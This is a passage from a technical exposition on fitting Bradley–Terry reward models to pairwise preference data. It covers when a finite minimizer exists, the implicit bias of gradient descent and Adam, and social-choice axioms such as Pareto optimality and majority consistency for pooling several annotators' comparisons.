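Engineers who train reward models rarely look for a separating vector directly. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which a person makes the recorded choice with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)), where z is the difference vector. The weights that make all the recorded choices most probable are those that minimize the loss

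L(w) = log(1 + exp(−w·z1)) + … + log(1 + exp(−w·zn)),

where log is the natural logarithm. A record adds almost nothing to the loss if w·z is large and positive. It adds log 2, about 0.69, if w·z = 0, and more if the model reverses the comparison. A total loss below log 2 therefore proves that the data are consistent, because a single tied or reversed comparison would add at least that much.

### When the loss has a minimum

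If w is a separating vector, the loss at tw tends to zero as t grows, but it is positive at every finite weight vector, so it has no finite minimizer. For z1 = (2, −1) and z2 = (−1, 2), the loss at t(1, 1) is 2 log(1 + exp(−t)), which is about 0.63 at t = 1 and 0.013 at t = 5. Ge, Halpern and colleagues therefore accept a ranking if weights with loss arbitrarily close to the infimum can produce it. On consistent data the infimum is zero, and weights with loss below log 2 reproduce every comparison.

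Some inconsistent data have no finite minimizer either. Suppose the difference vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The last two are opposites, so no separating vector exists. But adding a positive multiple of (1, 0) to any weights lowers the loss on the first record and leaves the other two unchanged. With w2 at its best value, zero, the loss falls towards 2 log 2 (about 1.39) as w1 grows, but never reaches it. More generally, there is no finite minimizer whenever some w has Aw ≥ 0 and Aw ≠ 0, because adding w to any weights lowers the loss on at least one record and raises it on none.

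In the remaining case, any w that gives one record a positive value gives another a negative value. By Stiemke's theorem, this happens exactly when a conflict certificate has positive weights on all the records. The loss then has a finite minimizer. To prove this, we can restrict w to the span of the difference vectors, since components perpendicular to all of them do not affect the loss. Every nonzero w in the span gives at least one record a negative value. The unit vectors in the span form a closed and bounded set, so there is a number c > 0 such that each of them gives some record a value of −c or less. The loss at any w in the span is therefore at least log(1 + exp(c|w|)), which is more than c|w|. The loss at w = 0 is n log 2, so any w longer than (n log 2)/c has a higher loss than w = 0, and the minimum lies within that distance of the origin.

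In the running example, z1, z2 and z3 = (−1, −1) have the certificate (1, 1, 1), so a finite minimizer exists. It is w = 0, with a loss of 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The fitted model gives all six answers the same reward, so it predicts that each answer in a pair is preferred with probability 1/2.

### Error probabilities as a certificate

For a recorded choice with difference vector zi, let

qi = 1/(1 + exp(w·zi))

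be the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. We can call this the model's error probability on that record. Differentiating the loss gives a gradient of −(q1z1 + … + qnzn). At a finite minimizer the gradient is zero, so

q1z1 + … + qnzn = 0.

Every qi is positive, so the error probabilities form a conflict certificate with positive weight on every record. This proves the converse of the existence result, and the two arguments together give another proof of Stiemke's theorem.

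The certificate also explains why the fit in the running example is w = 0. Every certificate for z1, z2 and z3 has three equal weights, so the three error probabilities must be equal, and so must the three values of w·z. These values always sum to zero, so each is zero.

For the earlier data with helpfulness differences of 1, 1, 1 and −5, the Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of about −0.15. The error probabilities are 0.54 on each of the first three choices and 0.32 on the fourth, so 3 × 0.54 ≈ 5 × 0.32, as the certificate requires. The model reverses the first three comparisons, as did the fit with the smallest total shortfall.

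When the gradient is zero, answers sampled using the model's choice probabilities have, on average, the same total score on each feature as the answers the annotator chose.

### Logistic regression and connected comparisons

These three cases are well known from logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of features. Multiplying each feature vector by +1 for yes and −1 for no gives the difference vectors. Albert and Anderson classified the cases in 1984. *On functional logistic regression* (2018) credits earlier work by Silvapulle and by Gourieroux and Monfort. Silvapulle's conditions already used convex cones.

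| Albert and Anderson's name | Certificates | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | None | Zero, never reached |
| Quasi-complete separation | Some, but none positive on every record | At least log 2, never reached |
| Overlap | At least one positive on every record | Reached at finite weights |

Candès and Sur (2018) state in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that no finite fit exists if some nonzero w has Aw ≥ 0. This is correct for their normally distributed features, but in general the theorem also requires Aw ≠ 0. If Aw = 0, adding w to any weights leaves the loss unchanged, so a finite minimizer can still exist, though it is not unique.

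Their theorem predicts which case will occur when there are many features and the choices follow a logistic model. For coin-toss choices, the boundary is two comparisons per feature, as in the previous section. The data stay consistent up to a higher boundary when the features predict the choices. If the true utility differences have a standard deviation of 2, their formula gives a boundary of about 2.9 comparisons per feature. For 4,096 features, that is almost 12,000 comparisons instead of 8,192. With more comparisons than that, a finite fit almost certainly exists, even though the annotator has a linear utility.

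Lester Ford published a condition in 1957 for indicator features, which give each option its own utility. Certificates for these features are sums of cycles, so a certificate with all weights positive exists exactly when every recorded preference lies on a cycle.

Ford's condition also makes the fitted utilities unique, apart from a constant added to all of them. The condition requires that however we divide the options into two groups, some option in the first has beaten one in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as strong connectivity, meaning that the arrows lead from any option to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits the result to Zermelo (1929) as well as Ford. Two cycles with no comparison between them meet the requirement for a finite minimizer but not Ford's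 condition, so the data don't determine the difference in utility between the cycles.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, connect Ford's result to Albert and Anderson's, using sports teams as their example. If a chain of wins leads from one team to another but no chain leads back, the fitted probability that the first beats the second is 1. If chains lead both ways, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If no chain leads either way, the data do not determine the probability. Butler and Whelan recommend checking for infinite differences in team strength this way before fitting, because a standard fitting procedure converges slowly or not at all when some estimates are infinite.

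When there are fewer features than options, strong connectivity still guarantees a finite minimizer, because a cycle is a conflict whatever the features are. But it is no longer necessary, since the running example has a finite minimizer and no cycle.

### Gradient descent on consistent data

Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking small steps against the gradient, each of which adds a small multiple of q1z1 + … + qnzn to the weights. It resembles the perceptron, except that each step adds all the difference vectors, weighted by their error probabilities. On consistent data the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges.

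Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for small enough steps, this limit is the maximum-margin direction. Once w is long, qi is close to exp(−w·zi), so almost all of each step comes from the records with the smallest values of w·zi. The limiting direction is therefore a non-negative combination of those records, which characterizes the maximum-margin vector.

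The first steps of gradient descent can go in a very different direction from the maximum-margin one. If the difference vectors are (2, −1) and (−2, 4), the maximum-margin direction is (5, 4). Starting from w = 0, both error probabilities are ½, so the first step is in the direction of the sum, (0, 3), which ranks the first pair in the wrong order. For almost all data sets, the loss after N steps is proportional to 1/N, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log N, so halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

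*Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) extends the result to all data sets. It splits the records into the two groups of Tucker's theorem, a separable part and a remainder. Some weights satisfy every record in the separable part strictly while tying every record in the remainder, and the remainder has a finite best fit. Gradient descent follows a ray whose starting point fits the remainder and whose direction has the largest margin on the separable part. For the records (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), w1 grows without limit while w2 stays at zero. If (0, 1) appeared twice, w2 would approach log 2, giving the more frequent choice a probability of 2/3.

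The direction also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, the usual algorithm in deep learning, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the direction with the largest margin among weights between −1 and 1, which is the solution of the linear program used earlier to test consistency. For example, given a single comparison with difference vector (2, 1), gradient descent approaches the direction (2, 1), while Adam approaches (1, 1). A new pair with difference vector (2, −3) gets a value of 1 under gradient descent's direction and −1 under Adam's, so the two algorithms rank the pair in opposite orders.

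That theorem applies when Adam uses all the data at every step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) show in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that the limit can change when each step uses a single record, an extreme version of the small batches used in practice. They construct data on which this version approaches the same direction as gradient descent. Their analysis omits the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier work found that with this constant, Adam's eventual limit is also the ordinary maximum-margin direction. So for open pairs, which the data do not settle, the trained model's ranking can depend on implementation details such as the batch size and this constant.

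*Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that with large, adaptive step sizes, gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily small loss within 1/γ² steps, where γ is the largest margin for weights of length 1. This matches the perceptron's bound for difference vectors of length at most 1, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The loss may rise during training. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that with a constant step size of 1/ε, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The exponent depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

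Large steps are riskier on conflicting data. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024) construct examples in which gradient descent enters a repeating cycle, even though the loss has a finite minimizer and the step size is small enough for gradient descent to converge when started near it. Weights that fail to converge are therefore not evidence that the data are consistent.

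### When a norm limit reverses a comparison

In practice, the weights stay finite because engineers stop training early or limit the size of the weights. Either can leave the model with some comparisons reversed, even when the data are consistent. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one annotator and three options.

Choosing numbers for their example, let the scores of three new answers for helpfulness and brevity, measured relative to h, be g = (1, 0), h = (0, 0) and k = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's utility has weights (0.5, 1), so g has a utility of 0.5, k has 0.05 and h has 0. She prefers g to h, g to k, and k to h, with difference vectors

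(1, 0), (1.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1).

If w must have length 1, the weights with the lowest loss, 1.34, are about (0.998, 0.055). They give k − h a value of −0.094, so the model ranks h above k, although a linear utility could satisfy all three preferences. To rank k above h, w2 must be larger than w1, which leaves less weight for helpfulness and lowers the values of the other two comparisons. Every separating vector of length 1 therefore has a loss of at least 1.49.

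Hollender and Kraiczy compare the norm limit to a budget. Comparisons with longer difference vectors, or in more common directions, have more influence on the direction of the weight vector. For very short weight vectors, the loss is approximately n log 2 − ½ w·(z1 + … + zn), so the best direction is close to that of the sum of the difference vectors. Here the sum is (2, 0), which gives brevity no weight. As the limit loosens, the best direction turns towards the maximum-margin direction, (1, 6), and the fit satisfies all three comparisons once the permitted length exceeds about 4.3. Early stopping can have a similar effect to a tight limit, since the first gradient step from zero also has the direction (1, 0).

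Changing the target probabilities can also keep the weights finite. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the usual loss gives every recorded choice a target probability of 1, which the model could match only with an infinite reward difference. Setting a target between 0 and 1 is equivalent to recording each comparison in both directions, with fractional counts. The data then contain both z and −z, so a certificate with all weights positive always exists, and so does a finite minimizer. But the linear model may still reverse some comparisons if it cannot match all the targets at once.

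### Noise or a missing feature

When data contain a conflict, the annotator may have a linear utility but sometimes choose the worse answer by chance, or she may have stable preferences that depend on something the features omit. A conflict certificate does not distinguish between these explanations, because a Bradley–Terry model gives every set of answers a positive probability. With the weights (1, 1), the three choices in the running example have probabilities of 73%, 73% and 12%, so an annotator with this utility would make all three about 6% of the time, while one who always responded to tone could make them every time.

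Asking the same questions again can help test whether a linear Bradley–Terry model fits. Under this model, the log-odds of choosing the preferred answer in pair i (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing it to the probability of not choosing it) are w·zi. So if numbers p1, …, pn, of any sign, satisfy p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0, the log-odds weighted by these numbers must also sum to zero. Conversely, if this holds for all such p, some w matches the log-odds exactly. A certificate thus gives an equation to test against the choice frequencies.

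Under a linear model, the three log-odds in the running example must sum to zero. Suppose we ask each question ten times, and the annotator makes the original choice seven times in the first pair, seven in the second and two in the third. The estimated log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and −1.39. Their sum is 0.31, which is close to zero, so the original choice of e over f was probably an error. If she instead makes the original choice nine times in every pair, the sum is about 6.6. Assuming her answers are independent, the probability of her making the original choice at least nine times in every pair is at most about one in 800,000 under any linear model, so the features almost certainly omit something that matters to her.

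### What the fit recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar study these choice probabilities directly instead of assuming that a utility produced them. They prove that minimizing the expected Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true choice probabilities and the model's. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

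If a model in the fitted family matches the true probabilities, the fit recovers them for the pairs in the data. Otherwise, it gives the closest approximation, which can change with the choice of pairs even if people's preferences stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial data on 16 items. They altered choice probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them exactly, but the best-fitting model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the intended ones in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original data and 0.07 for the altered data. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More data improved the approximation but could not remove the error caused by the model's form.

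They also show that if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two distributions, the choice probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The reward of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected ones. This reward need not be linear in any particular features, so the result does not remove the conflicts in a linear model.

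Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence between the chosen and rejected answers, for example when someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one, is a warning that the model may be wrong. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, however. If a person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly but she sees only pairs of answers similar in length, the chosen and rejected answers will be dependent even though the model is correct. A statistical test of independence could therefore raise a false alarm, and the authors expect such tests to be difficult with many features.

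In their analysis, how accurately a reward model ranks new pairs depends on the size of the true reward differences and on how well the training comparisons cover the directions that matter in the test. They call this coverage connectivity. For a linear model, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and it is low when the training comparisons barely vary in some direction that matters in the test.

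The experiment on real data used four linear reward models, each trained on the fixed internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 comparisons from a different data set. All four were tested on comparisons from UltraFeedback, labeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Average reward difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
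| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest reward differences but gives higher accuracy than the two safety data sets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. They attribute UltraFeedback's higher accuracy to its larger reward differences. However, UltraFeedback also matches the test data, and four data sets are too few to separate these influences.

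The reward differences are also hard to interpret. A difference of 10 corresponds to a choice probability above 99.99%, but people's judgements of chatbot answers are probably far less certain. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so 10,000 comparisons give only about 2.4 per feature, and the training data may well have been consistent as a result. If so, the loss had no finite minimizer, and the size of the reward differences depended partly on when training stopped.

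## Pooling the comparisons of several people

So far, the records could all have come from one annotator. Data sets for reward models usually pool the choices of many people, who may each have a linear utility but with different weights. These differences are another possible source of conflict, besides noise and missing features.

### Majorities without a linear utility

Suppose three annotators judge the three pairs of the running example. Each annotator has a linear utility over helpfulness and brevity, and the table gives the value of w·z for each comparison.

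| Annotator's weights | z1 = (2, −1) | z2 = (−1, 2) | z3 = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Each column has two positive numbers, so two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer c to d, and two prefer e to f. These are the three preferences that no linear utility can represent together. No annotator made a mistake, and the majority preferences contain no cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all nine votes has w = 0, as it did for the single annotator.

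The first two annotators each dislike one of the features, but majorities can conflict even if everyone likes every feature. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues give an example with three features and seven options. If the options are chatbot answers, six are specialists that score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the seventh is an all-rounder that scores ¼ on each. The three annotators might have the weights (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each ranks the specialist that scores 1 on her favorite feature first and the all-rounder second, so at least two of the three prefer the all-rounder to any given specialist.

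The majority preferences form a complete ranking with the all-rounder at the top, but no linear utility can rank it first. The all-rounder's utility is (w1 + w2 + w3)/4, which is less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the specialists has a utility equal to that absolute weight.

Unanimous comparisons never conflict in this way if every annotator has a linear utility. Each annotator's weight vector has a positive inner product with the difference vector of every unanimous comparison, so it separates those comparisons. So does any linear combination of the annotators' weight vectors with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero.

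Only such sums agree with the annotators on everything they could be unanimous about, provided some change in the features would please them all. To prove this, let v1, …, vn be the annotators' weights, and suppose that w·x > 0 for every change x that all of them approve. Then no x satisfies vi·x > 0 for every i and −w·x ≥ 0. By Motzkin's theorem, with the annotators' weights in the role of strict difference vectors, there are non-negative numbers with

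p1v1 + … + pnvn − qw = 0

and at least one p positive. If q were zero, the p's would form a certificate that no change pleases everyone. So q is positive, and dividing by it expresses w as a non-negative combination of the annotators' weights.

In the running example, the three annotators' weights add up to zero, so no change pleases all of them. Unanimity therefore does not restrict w.

### Two axioms for a pooled ranking

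Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice. Each annotator submits a complete ranking of the options that comes from a linear utility, and a rule turns these rankings into a single ranking. The output must also come from a linear utility, because the rule has to score options that nobody ranked. They test rules against two axioms from voting theory:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers x to y, the output ranks x above y.
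- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and a linear utility can produce that ranking, the rule outputs it.

The second axiom does not constrain the result in the all-rounder example, where the majority ranking exists but is not linear. Without features, every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality, and some also satisfy majority consistency.

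### Why fitting a convex loss fails both

Ge and colleagues prove that a rule fails both axioms if it chooses the linear utility with the lowest total loss, for any non-decreasing convex loss that falls below its value at zero. This covers the Bradley–Terry loss and the total shortfall. Their counterexample has six options. (One of the weight vectors they give, (1, 1), does not produce the ranking assigned to it, but a larger weight on the second feature does.)

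Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the counterexample to four options. In an illustration of their version with numbers chosen for this report, four new answers have helpfulness and brevity scores of (0, 0), (0.01, 0.01), (3, −4) and (4, −6), relative to the first. Two annotators care only about helpfulness and the third only about brevity. All three prefer the second answer to the first, because it is slightly better on both features, and they split two to one on the other five pairs.

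A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 18 votes has weights of about (−0.07, −0.19). Both are negative, although no annotator dislikes either feature. The model also ranks the first answer above the second, when everyone prefers the second. It violates majority consistency too, because the majority ranks the answers by helpfulness and the weights (1, 0) would reproduce that ranking.

When people split two to one on a pair, the best fit for that pair alone is a utility difference of log 2, about 0.69. The five disputed pairs cannot all have this difference, because the difference between the first and fourth answers is the sum of two others. In the best overall fit, the third answer scores about 0.55 above the first, and the fourth about 0.31 above the third. With two features, only one weight vector produces these differences. The more helpful answers are also much less brief, so a negative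 weight on brevity can raise their scores relative to the others. The model ranks the two nearly identical answers in the opposite order from the unanimous choice, but this barely worsens the fit because it still gives that choice a probability of 49.9%.

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the disputed votes keep the weights finite, much as the norm limit did for a single annotator.

Pareto optimality fails because the utility has to be linear. If each option could have any reward, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss would make the predicted number of votes for each option equal the number it received. The rewards would then rank the options by total votes, which is the Borda count, a classical voting rule. If everyone prefers x to y, then x wins at least as many votes as y against every other option, and all the votes between the two, so x would receive the higher reward.

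The Borda count can still violate majority consistency. If three of five annotators rank X above Y above Z, and the other two rank Y above Z above X, the majority ranking is X, Y, Z. But Y receives seven votes and X only six, so the Borda count ranks Y first.

### Rules that use majorities

One remedy is to record only the majority's choice for each pair and fit the loss to those records. If a linear utility can produce the majority ranking, the records are consistent and the fit reproduces all of them. The rule therefore satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues show that it fails Pareto optimality, as does every other rule that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair.

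The proof extends the all-rounder example to four features, with eight specialists and an all-rounder that scores 1/5 on each feature. Each of five annotators ranks one of the four positive specialists first, the all-rounder second, and the negative specialists last. The all-rounder wins a majority against every specialist as long as no more than two annotators rank the same specialist first.

No linear utility ranks the all-rounder first, so the rule must place some specialist above it. Five people can divide their first choices among three of the four specialists, two, two and one, and all prefer the all-rounder to the fourth. For each specialist, Ge and colleagues find a set of five such rankings in which everyone prefers the all-rounder to that specialist. All four sets produce the same majority preferences, so the rule gives the same result for each, and in at least one set it reverses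 a unanimous preference.

The linear ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues show that it can violate Pareto optimality. Finding this ranking is also a form of the hard repair problem, in which we delete as few comparisons as possible.

Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It starts from the Copeland score, the number of other options that an option beats by majority, and fills the output ranking from the top:

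1. It takes the options in order of Copeland score and asks of each whether some linear utility ranks it first and agrees with every unanimous preference. The linear program w·z ≥ 1 answers this question.
2. It gives first place to the first option that passes.
3. It fills the second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues down the ranking.

At least one option passes at every step, because there is always a linear utility consistent with the ranking so far. At the start, any annotator's weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences, and at each later step, some linear utility already yields the places filled so far. With m options, the rule requires solving at most about m² linear programs.

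In the example with three features, the all-rounder has the highest Copeland score but fails the test for first place, so the positive specialist in the first feature ranks first and the all-rounder second. The remaining places match the first annotator's ranking. Of all linear rankings, hers agrees best with the scores, place by place, although the other two annotators have quite different priorities.

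Applying the rule requires knowing the majority's choice on every pair and which choices are unanimous. When each person compares only a few pairs, Ge and colleagues suggest either estimating this information by sampling or fitting a weight vector to each person's answers and using it to fill in the missing comparisons.

### Richer models and balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can also occur when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree instead of a linear function. For each k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 options with two features for which the best-fitting polynomial of degree at most k violates both axioms. They place k + 1 options on each of k lines, so that only one such polynomial gives all the options their ideal rewards. That polynomial is linear and decreases in both features, although each annotator likes one feature and is indifferent to the other.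 Two nearly identical options then produce the violation, as in the four-answer example, which is the case k = 1.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. For every fixed width of at least two, there are options and a finite limit on the network's parameters for which the best fit violates Pareto optimality. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers.

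In each case, the options depend on the model's size. If we fix the options, and no two have the same features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each option any reward. The fit then ranks the options by Borda count, which respects unanimity. So the theorems show that no fixed model satisfies Pareto optimality on all data, but a large model may still satisfy it on the options in its own training set.

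Hollender and Kraiczy also show that better data can help. Their result assumes that the difference vectors all have the same length and cover every direction evenly, and that at least two annotators have weights in different directions. The best linear fit under the Bradley–Terry loss, or many other convex losses, then agrees with every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared.

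The proof uses the symmetry of evenly spread data, which makes each annotator's loss depend only on the length of w and the angle between w and her own weights. A smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose w reversed a direction x that everyone approves. We could then turn w towards x, without changing its length, so that its angle with every annotator's weights became smaller. This would lower the total loss, so w could not have been the best fit.

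Even if the difference vectors cover all directions evenly, the Bradley–Terry fit can still violate Pareto optimality when their lengths depend on their direction. Engineers can remove this dependence by dividing each vector by its length before computing the loss. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet know how many would be enough.

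Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data. If 51% of the annotators have weights v1 and the rest have weights v2, majority consistency requires w to point exactly along v1. If 2% of the annotators switched from v1 to v2, w would have to jump to the direction of v2. A fit to balanced data instead gives a direction between v1 and v2 that moves gradually as the shares change. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore doubt that majority consistency is desirable in this setting.

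### A correction for each option

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far the rewards must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They give each option x a slack s(x), which can be positive or negative, so that its reward is w·φ(x) + s(x). Their first linear program is

minimize the sum of |s(x)| over all options, subject to w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) + s(x) − s(y) ≥ η for every required preference of x over y, and −1 ≤ wj ≤ 1 for every feature j.

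Here η > 0 is a margin chosen in advance. The required preferences are the unanimous ones and those of a majority, except for some majority preferences that the method drops to break cycles. The method orders the options by how many others beat them, from fewest to most, and drops every majority preference that goes against this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and so does every option that beats x, so y has more defeats than x.

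The program always has a solution, even if some annotators do not have linear utilities. The Copeland-based rule has no such guarantee, because without linear utilities even the unanimous preferences may conflict.

However, slack exists only for the options in the data, so a deployed model has to rank new answers using w alone. The w with the least slack may rank badly. In one example with a single feature and four options, that w reverses four of the six comparisons, while a weight of the opposite sign would reverse only two. The second program therefore adds λ times the total shortfall of w to the objective. This is the penalty from the earlier section on testing data, with η in place of 1. A larger λ favors weights that rely less on the slack.

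The bounds on the total slack depend little on the features. With w = 0, slack alone can produce any ranking of m options by spacing their rewards η apart around zero. The absolute values then sum to η⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so the total in the first program is at most this amount. For some data, it must be at least half as large. In the second program, the total is at most (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋ for any λ, where Δ is the length of the longest difference vector among the required preferences. Choosing η below 1/m² keeps the total in the first program below ¼ for any data, so a small total does not show that a linear utility nearly fits.

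A positive total slack does not prove that the data are inconsistent either, because η may be larger than any margin that weights between −1 and 1 can achieve. For example, z1 and z2 are consistent, but their minimum total slack is 2 when η = 2. Adding z3 makes the data inconsistent, and the minimum total is then 3η, which can be made as small as we like by choosing a small η. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that for consistent data the slack is zero exactly when η is no larger than the largest attainable margin. Zero slack therefore proves consistency, but proving inconsistency requires a conflict certificate, which they express as a feature-balanced flow.

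They tested both programs on data from a study of deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements, and represented each statement with 768 features from a pretrained text encoder. The table shows how many required preferences the linear part w reversed when η = 0.00001.

| Method | All required preferences | Unanimous | Other majority |
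|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Second program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The violation rate falls from 17.51% for the Bradley–Terry model to 1.39%, which is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%. Nasipuri and colleagues call the percentage-point difference a reduction of 16.12%. The difference between the two programs is small compared with the variation across samples, which is about one percentage point.

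The table counts violations on the same preferences that the programs take as constraints, so it measures fit and not prediction. It also favors the programs, which are fitted to these preferences, while the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the share of votes on each pair. Three comparisons between neighbors determine a ranking of four statements, so the 500 majority rankings amount to at most 1,500 comparisons. Because there are 768 features, any 768 of these comparisons can be reproduced by some w if their difference vectors are linearly independent, whatever the annotators chose. A test on new questions would show how much of the programs' advantage remains.

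### What a richer representation changes

Adding features is the other obvious response to a conflict. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study this response for pooled data in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They assume that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with her own utility, and they average the annotators' choice probabilities on each pair. The reward can be any function of the features, linear or not. Its excess loss is its expected loss minus that of a model that predicts every average probability exactly.

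The excess loss is exactly the sum of two parts, the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from answers that have identical features and therefore must receive the same reward. The agreement cost comes from probabilities that no single reward can match, even after averaging over answers with identical features.

In their example, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with an average probability of 2/3. Suppose the only feature is 1 for X and Z and 0 for Y. X beats Y two thirds of the time and Z beats Y one third of the time, so after averaging, every probability is ½. A constant reward fits these probabilities exactly, so the whole excess loss is embedding loss. Adding a second feature that distinguishes X from Z removes the embedding loss, but the probabilities then form a cycle. The best reward is still constant, and the whole excess loss is now agreement cost.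 The total is about 0.057 per pair in both cases.

The second feature therefore revealed a conflict that already existed. With one feature, the majority preference for Z over X had a difference vector of zero, which is itself a conflict certificate. As in the example with tone, adding a feature to fixed comparisons can remove certificates but never create them.

Dong and colleagues prove that lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost move in opposite directions as the representation becomes finer. In experiments with simulated data and people's joke ratings and sushi rankings, adding dimensions reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, and they conclude that the richest representation may not be the best.

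The decomposition alone does not support this conclusion. If each representation refines the one before, a reward need not depend on the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss never rises. An increase in the total would then have to come from how the reward was fitted, such as using too little data for the number of dimensions. This is a familiar reason to limit the number of features, but it also applies to a single annotator.

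### Axioms or prediction error

Minimizing the average loss makes sense if the annotators are all estimating the same thing, such as which of two answers is more accurate, because their disagreements are then noise, which pooling reduces. Ge and colleagues argue that it makes less sense when people disagree because they have different values, since there is no common truth to estimate. In that case, they argue, axioms are a better way to judge a rule.

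Pareto optimality is the better justified of the two axioms. We cannot justify reversing a unanimous preference as a compromise, because nobody gains from it. The axiom is also easy to enforce when the annotators have linear utilities. The unanimous comparisons are then always consistent, so we can minimize the Bradley–Terry loss while requiring w·z to be at least some small positive number on each of them, and the problem remains convex.

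It is less clear how much this would improve a reward model. In the four-answer example, the model reversed the order of two nearly identical answers, and in the deliberation data the Bradley–Terry model reversed only 2.24% of the unanimous preferences. Unanimity also becomes rare as the number of annotators grows. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the axiom to written principles instead of people, treating each principle as one annotator. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should then receive the higher reward, and a reward model that failed to give it one would clearly be defective.

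Majority consistency is more controversial, because it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%. But on every pair, the majority's choice is the best guess of what a randomly chosen annotator will prefer. So if a linear utility can produce the majority ranking, no other ranking makes fewer wrong predictions. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss can still give different weights, because the loss scores probabilities. If a linear model cannot match the vote share on every pair, the weights that minimize the loss may contradict the majority on some pairs to fit the vote shares on others more closely. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the model's users need the probabilities or only the ranking.

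Average error also depends on which pairs are in the data. A mistake on a rare kind of answer barely affects the average, but a language model trained to maximize the reward may learn to produce that kind of answer more often. Axioms that cover only the recorded options have the same weakness. The stronger version of Pareto optimality covers every direction, so it extends to new answers. By the argument at the start of this section, it holds whenever some change would please everyone and w is a combination of the annotators' weights with non-negative coefficients, at least one of them positive. Using this guarantee would require enough comparisons from each person to estimate her weights separately, and pooled data sets rarely contain that many.
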